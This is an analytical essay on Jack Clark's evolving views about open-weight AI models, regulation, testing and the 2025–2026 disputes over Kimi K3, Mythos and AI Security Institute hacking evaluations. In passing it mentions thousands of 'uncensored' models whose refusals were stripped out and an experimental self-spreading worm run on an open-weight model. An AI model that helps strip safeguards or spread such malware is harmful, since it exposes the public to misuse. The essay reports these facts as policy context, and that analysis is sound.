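In the first year or two, a government that wanted to control models of this quality would have to deal with only a few companies, but after five years it would face thousands of small firms and university departments. The falling cost therefore limits how long control can last, but it doesn't show that controlling the newest models is impossible. Whether a few years of control are worth having depends on how people use them, for example to fix software flaws before everyone has a tool for finding them.

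If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, other people avoid the costs in the table and pay only to run the model. The same figures can therefore support opposite conclusions about openness. Someone who thinks a capability is harmless can argue that withholding it is pointless because everyone will have it soon, while someone who thinks it is dangerous can reply that publishing the weights gives up all the time there was to prepare.

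### Policy as a ratchet

Clark's main conclusion was that people who work on AI policy should ask for less. He now believed that "a little goes a long way", and preferred a few ideas that would be good in any future to a large bet on one future. He was especially wary of giving governments new powers. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, meaning that whatever power a government gets today is the least it will have later.

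For this reason he found himself "increasingly at odds" with several ideas then circulating in AI policy:

- requiring a licence to develop AI systems
- making it harder and more expensive to deploy large open-source models (by which he presumably meant open-weight ones)
- halting AI development worldwide for a time
- creating new government bodies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment
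- using "safety" as a catch-all justification for oversight without measured risks behind it

He granted that these ideas had merits but wanted people to treat them as "dangerous things in themselves". He thought people who expected AI to destroy humanity could come to feel that the threat justified almost anything, and could fail to notice how unpopular their proposals were.

Clark opposed laws that would burden open models, but this wasn't an endorsement of open weights. He didn't urge any developer, including Anthropic, to publish its best models. A person can consistently want a company to keep its weights private and oppose a law requiring it to.

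The ratchet argument has some weaknesses. Clark's one example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he blamed for discouraging reactor construction, though he hedged with the word "apparent". He also wrote of power given to governments, "I guarantee we will not be able to take it back", which is a confident prediction in an essay about the dangers of confident prediction. And he didn't mention that releasing weights is irreversible. A legislature can repeal a law, even if it rarely does, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If irreversibility is a reason for caution about regulation, it is also a reason for caution about releasing weights.

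Clark was still open to changing his mind. If AI kept improving as he and his colleagues expected, he wrote, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions". He wasn't sure that anyone had worked out how much liberty would be lost if the warnings were right and how much opportunity would be lost if they were wrong.

### Monitoring, testing and SB 1047

Clark still supported one proposal from 2019 without reservation. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI had asked governments to track AI's spread and social effects and to measure the progress of its capabilities. Clark said he had pushed the idea ever since. He had called for more money for NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, and had explained why Anthropic wanted third-party testing, in which someone other than the developer evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities.

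Clark reasoned that disputes about AI policy usually come down to different assumptions about how fast particular capabilities will improve. Better measurement helps whichever side turns out to be right. It also addresses his complaint that GPT-2's developers had asserted dangers they hadn't tested. Developers also don't know their own models very well. In March 2023, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the full range of what GPT-4 could do, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *4 items tagged "jackclark"*.

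Clark did not resolve one difficulty with testing open-weight models. A test is most useful before the weights are public, but somebody must then be able to delay the release if an outside tester finds something alarming. That could be the developer, who may have commercial reasons to go ahead, or a public body with the power to block it, which is close to the licensing system Clark feared.

That summer California's legislature was considering such questions in SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans and clarified when they were liable for catastrophes. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the liability rules would make frontier open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" in the future. Others thought the amendments had dealt with the threat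 to open models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had worried that requiring developers to be able to shut models down might ban open ones in practice, but in a statement quoted in *AI #78* he considered the problem resolved.

Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the company asked them to drop a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, among other changes, and they did. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told California's governor in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic did not mention open-weight models in the letter, but it predicted serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years", the sort of dated forecast that Clark had warned about in June.

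McKay reported in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* that Clark posted the letter online with a note that it "isn't an endorsement". *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a round-up of reactions to the bill, has a fuller version of his post, in which he added that "on a personal level" the bill struck him as typical of the problems society has with safety in a fast-moving industry. He asked how to balance precaution against "an experimental and empirically driven mindset" and what role third parties should have, and thought there were few obvious answers. He gave no personal view on whether the governor should sign the bill or how it would affect open models. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic's support in 2025 for the bill's successor, SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter described as weaker, was again the company's position.

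### The 2025 argument over GPT-2

OpenAI published its own reassessment of GPT-2 in March 2025, and Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release with Clark, objected to it. Nolan (2025) described the dispute in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI now attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. The company wrote that people who expected a jump could only practise for it by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It said it now saw progress as continuous and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them.

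Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with the approach it now recommended. Many security experts had thanked it at the time.

Statements by OpenAI's staff in 2019 mostly support Brundage. They expected larger models to bring further gains, and Clark described gradual improvement when he talked about what might change after "two or three more years of progress". OpenAI was right that practice had been one of the motives, but practice also makes sense if danger grows slowly. Brundage's "100%" is a little generous, since OpenAI announced GPT-2 without a release schedule and adopted the staged approach only in May.

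Brundage's larger worry was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was preparing to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", which he called a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI. Although Clark also demanded strong evidence, he was mostly worried about laws, which he expected to be permanent, while Brundage was defending a company's decision to wait. OpenAI could end its delay whenever it liked, and did so after nine months. By Clark's ratchet argument, a voluntary delay should need less evidence than a licensing law.

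## Open-weight models near the frontier, 2025 to 2026

Clark's 2024 essay was about a model that was five years old. Seven months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was nearly as good as the best commercial models. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek also used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 sample answers, then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and it made the smaller models much better at reasoning.

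Clark wrote in his newsletter that this was the surprising part, because anyone who downloaded R1 could now do the same to other models. He called the release a one-way ratchet for AI capabilities, a metaphor he had used in 2024 only for government power.

He also thought there was little time. In a post that Willison reproduced, Clark promised that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI", especially about the speed of progress. He told Politico that in late 2026 or early 2027 developers would build systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. If open-weight models trailed by a year, anyone could download such a system by early 2028.

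That summer Clark covered Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, and then a possible way of making such releases safer. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data. A user who trained away the filtered model's refusals would still have to find the missing material and teach it to the model to make it dangerous. But the method doesn't stop a user from pasting dangerous material into a prompt, and it is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A developer can probably remove most of the knowledge about pandemic viruses without hurting a model's ability to write software, whereas a model that is good at finding bugs in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker.

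### The Mythos forecast

Hacking became the main test of Clark's views in April 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had found unknown security flaws in every major web browser and operating system, and the company gave it only to selected organisations to help fix them. This resembled OpenAI's early sharing of GPT-2 with partners, except that Anthropic had already seen its model find dangerous flaws.

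According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark told a conference that Mythos was "not a special model" and that other companies would soon have equally capable ones. He said that within a year and a half "there'll be open-source models from China that ...".

This forecast is better than the ones OpenAI made about GPT-2 because it specifies a capability and a deadline, October 2027. It is still a little hard to check, because a model that appears in 2027 will be searching software that Mythos's users have already repaired. It could therefore find fewer flaws even if it is no worse at finding them. A fair comparison would use the same tests for both models, under the same conditions.

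In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models, published a comparison of open-weight models with closed models older than Mythos. Clark reported its results for two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *Import AI 465* on 20 July. The Institute ran them on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and looked for closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. V4-Pro fell between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

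The open models did less well on a simulated network called The Last Ones, where a model has to chain many steps into a complete attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. Clark thought this fitted a general pattern in which open-weight models look strong but sometimes lack "the generalization magic juice" of closed ones.

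If the gap of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026, about a year before Clark's deadline. In June, Clark had suggested a longer gap, saying on the Odd Lots podcast that China might be 6 to 12 months behind and that he leaned towards 12 (*Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, transcript from The Transcript Desk). With a 12-month gap, an open-weight model would match Mythos in April 2027, still six months before his deadline.

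This arithmetic may not be a reliable prediction. The Institute's 2026 range is based on only two open models, and Mythos was a large jump, which could take longer to copy than an ordinary new version. Finding and exploiting flaws in a real browser is also probably more like the long operation than the narrow tests.

Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, seemed at first to close most of the remaining gap. Clark wrote that K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, typically matched or trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard tests. But he suspected "benchmaxxing", tuning a model to do well on well-known tests at the expense of everything else. The AI Security Institute planned to run its hacking tests on K3 once Moonshot published the weights.

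Some results Clark reported in the autumn fit his suspicion. Humanity's Sixth Sense is a set of questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether more books would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.6, but K3 got only 25.5, and a fast, cheap version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 got 26.8. A model can do poorly on these questions and still be good at breaking into computers, so these scores are weak evidence about the Mythos forecast.

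### Control, and what a release does to it

Clark's fullest argument about open weights in this period is one paragraph on Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*. He starts by claiming that "most notions of AI policy and AI safety rest on control". Because a small number of companies run the powerful models, he argues, it is possible to intervene both in the model itself and on the company's platform, with filters and checks on customers.

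Clark's own proposals mostly work this way. On Odd Lots he suggested that drug developers might use the strongest biology models after an identity check like those banks run on customers. But some policies don't depend on AI companies' cooperation. In the same interview, he mentioned that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a letter asking for better screening of gene synthesis, the made-to-order production of DNA. A firm that sells DNA can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model the customer used.

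The number of companies near the frontier may not stay small either, even if nobody releases model weights. In *Import AI 478*, Clark described Mirendil, a start-up where one researcher trained a model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. The model beat GLM-5.3 but not Kimi K3 in the company's comparisons. Clark's 2024 essay discussed the same fall in cost, but for models much further from the frontier.

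Clark argues that publishing weights like K3's would mean "diffusing broadly uncontrollable powerful AI into the world". He is right that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and there is some evidence of how quickly people use that freedom. In *Import AI 473* he reported that the start-up 10a Labs had counted 3,471 collections of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, whose makers had removed the models' tendency to refuse requests. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting one copy would achieve little. Chinese models' share of new uncensored models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the spring of 2025.

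"Uncontrollable" is too strong for a model of K3's size, at least at first. If each weight takes up one byte, K3 needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than four servers with eight 80-gigabyte processors each can provide. People ran LLaMA on a MacBook within days of the leak, but most people who want K3 will have to rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model. Those companies could check customers and watch for abuse, although there may be many of them in many countries. A criminal group with enough money can avoid these hosts, and smaller models tend to catch up with larger ones. In *Import AI 467*, Clark covered an experiment in which researchers built a self-spreading computer worm that ran on an open-weight model, and no company could cut it off.

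Clark then says that wide release will have "a vast range of positive effects". He expects a boom in entrepreneurship and more "sovereign intelligence", by which he seems to mean AI that its users control themselves. He gives no examples in that issue, but his newsletter covered a good one in the autumn. Periodic Labs, a start-up that uses AI to search for new materials, took Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and trained it further on data from its own laboratory. The model's score on the company's test of reading X-ray measurements rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. Periodic Labs used 1,300 processors, while developers use tens of thousands to train a big model from scratch.

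When Clark recorded Odd Lots on 17 June, Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable because of a dispute with the US government over national security, and he couldn't say when it would return. A business that had built its product on downloaded weights would not have lost access in this way.

Clark's last premise, that there will also be "various unknown unknowns", is the weakest part of the argument. In 2024 he had said that strong claims demand strong evidence, and nobody can weigh a harm that he doesn't name. He did name one elsewhere in the issue. He wrote that the gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier" was shrinking, and quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before others could get today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. But the known misuse of open weights so far looks much milder.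 Clark thought the uncensored models were mostly for "porny or scammy purposes", which he called "totally normal" for a new technology.

He concludes from these premises only that the gap between closed and widely available models will shape the next few years of policy. He doesn't ask Moonshot to withhold the weights or the US government to ban them. The short story at the end of the issue, which he said the debate over open weights had partly inspired, is ambivalent too. In it, a few giant machines hold the world in a wasteful stalemate until one breaks itself up into thousands of smaller systems, which burn down the old order and make change possible again. The story isn't a policy proposal, but it suggests that he doesn't see danger only in openness.

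### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 also alarmed officials in Washington, who were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, when Willison (2026) summarised the dispute in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

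The signatories first argue that open weights have commercial benefits, because they let a small firm build on an advanced model without paying to train one and keep customers from becoming dependent on a single provider. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal only with unlawful copying.

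Dario Amodei answered three days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, for which it wouldn't matter whether anyone published the weights. He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as intended, and thought open weights could make these worse. But he saw no use in forbidding US businesses to use them, since the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for three other things:

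- No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling.
- A crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- Mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defenders. He thought a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. In software, a defender can sometimes fix a flaw the day he learns of it. The letter's signatories argued almost entirely from software, which leaves a serious gap in their case. Amodei didn't claim to know whether any particular model posed this risk, and he wanted testing to settle it.

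Critics thought the three measures would have much the same effect as a ban. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in a headline about open-weight models that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that distillation is a form of learning, and that Anthropic had little standing to call it theft after building a library of pirated books. He also doubted that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Fable 5, which had been out for only a short time. He wrote that if the US restricted open weights, the rest of the world would build on tools from elsewhere.

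David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, made a broader accusation. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said Anthropic was using fear to get strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would remove start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Such a strategy is called "regulatory capture", and Anthropic does have an incentive to pursue it. Shortly before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observed that closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. The letter's signatories also have interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

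Amodei replied to the charge of self-interest by pointing out that he had rejected a ban on US businesses using Chinese models. Such a ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition, he wrote, "but that has never been my goal". His rejection of it is some evidence against the charge, because the ban was a real possibility and would have helped Anthropic directly. However, chip controls and action on distillation would also slow Anthropic's rivals, so his answer doesn't show that the company gives up anything by supporting them.

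Mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open-weight models, depending on what the tests require. Suppose a test finds that a model could explain how to make a dangerous virus but refuses to. A closed developer could reasonably pass by keeping the refusals in place and monitoring its customers. An open-weight developer would have to show that the model stays safe after someone else has retrained it, which few can do today. The same rule would then block many open models and few closed ones, though this would not necessarily be unfair, since the difference in risk is real. Amodei wrote favourably of proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular" training, which might make open weights safer and, if it works, keep testing from becoming a ban.

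Another problem with the proposal is that American testing would delay American open-weight models but not Kimi, because Moonshot is outside US law. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global and that China's government would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

### What Clark himself has endorsed

Amodei wrote the reply in the first person and called it "my and Anthropic's position". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and since the spring he has also headed the Anthropic Institute, which Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) describes as a forum for thinking through the challenges AI poses to society. He probably doesn't oppose the company's position, but that doesn't establish that he holds the same view on each of the three measures.

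Clark has supported testing models. When the Odd Lots hosts asked whether an outside body should have to approve new models, as auditors approve a company's accounts, he said that "we" had recently proposed something similar for national-security risks and that it was "clearly a sensible way" to check for those risks. In *Import AI 465* he welcomed a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, under which companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Clark called the plan "reassuringly specific" and said Anthropic's proposals were "somewhat toothier". He did not say in either place how an open-weight model should pass such a review.

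He also wants companies to publish more about risk. On Odd Lots he said that the kind of people who work at AI labs shouldn't be the only ones "calling the shots" about what the public learns, and that the law should eventually require disclosure. When asked in the same interview whether Anthropic might move towards cheaper or more open-source models, he pointed to its smaller Claude models, which are closed, and said the company had to keep exploring the frontier.

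Clark seems to like Western companies publishing weights. In *Import AI 476* he covered two planned releases, Beam from the American start-up Reflection and Mistral Large 4 from France's Mistral. He teased both as "worse-than-Chinese", but wrote that companies like Reflection gave the US a chance to get back to the open-weight frontier, and called Mistral Europe's best hope for an AI champion. He didn't object to either release, even though Mistral advertised its model's skill at security work and low refusal rate.

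On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, Clark joined more than 1,300 employees of AI companies in signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't mention open weights. In 2024 Clark had opposed a worldwide halt. The signatories are asking for the ability to slow down, and Clark said on Odd Lots that the world needed that option in case the evidence ever justified using it.

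He went further in October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He said AI was now speeding up science so much that "the singularity is here", and asked for "unusual and serious rules for this technology and the companies building it". He wanted more countries to share in the benefits through electricity, data centres and laboratories, but did not discuss open weights.

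Pacing AI development is hard to combine with releasing open weights. When Clark reviewed a research agenda on pacing in September, he relayed its distinction between chips, which only one group can use at a time, and weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. A government can count chips and tax or redirect them. An agreement to slow down could therefore limit the next training run, but it would not affect the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded or what they were building with them.
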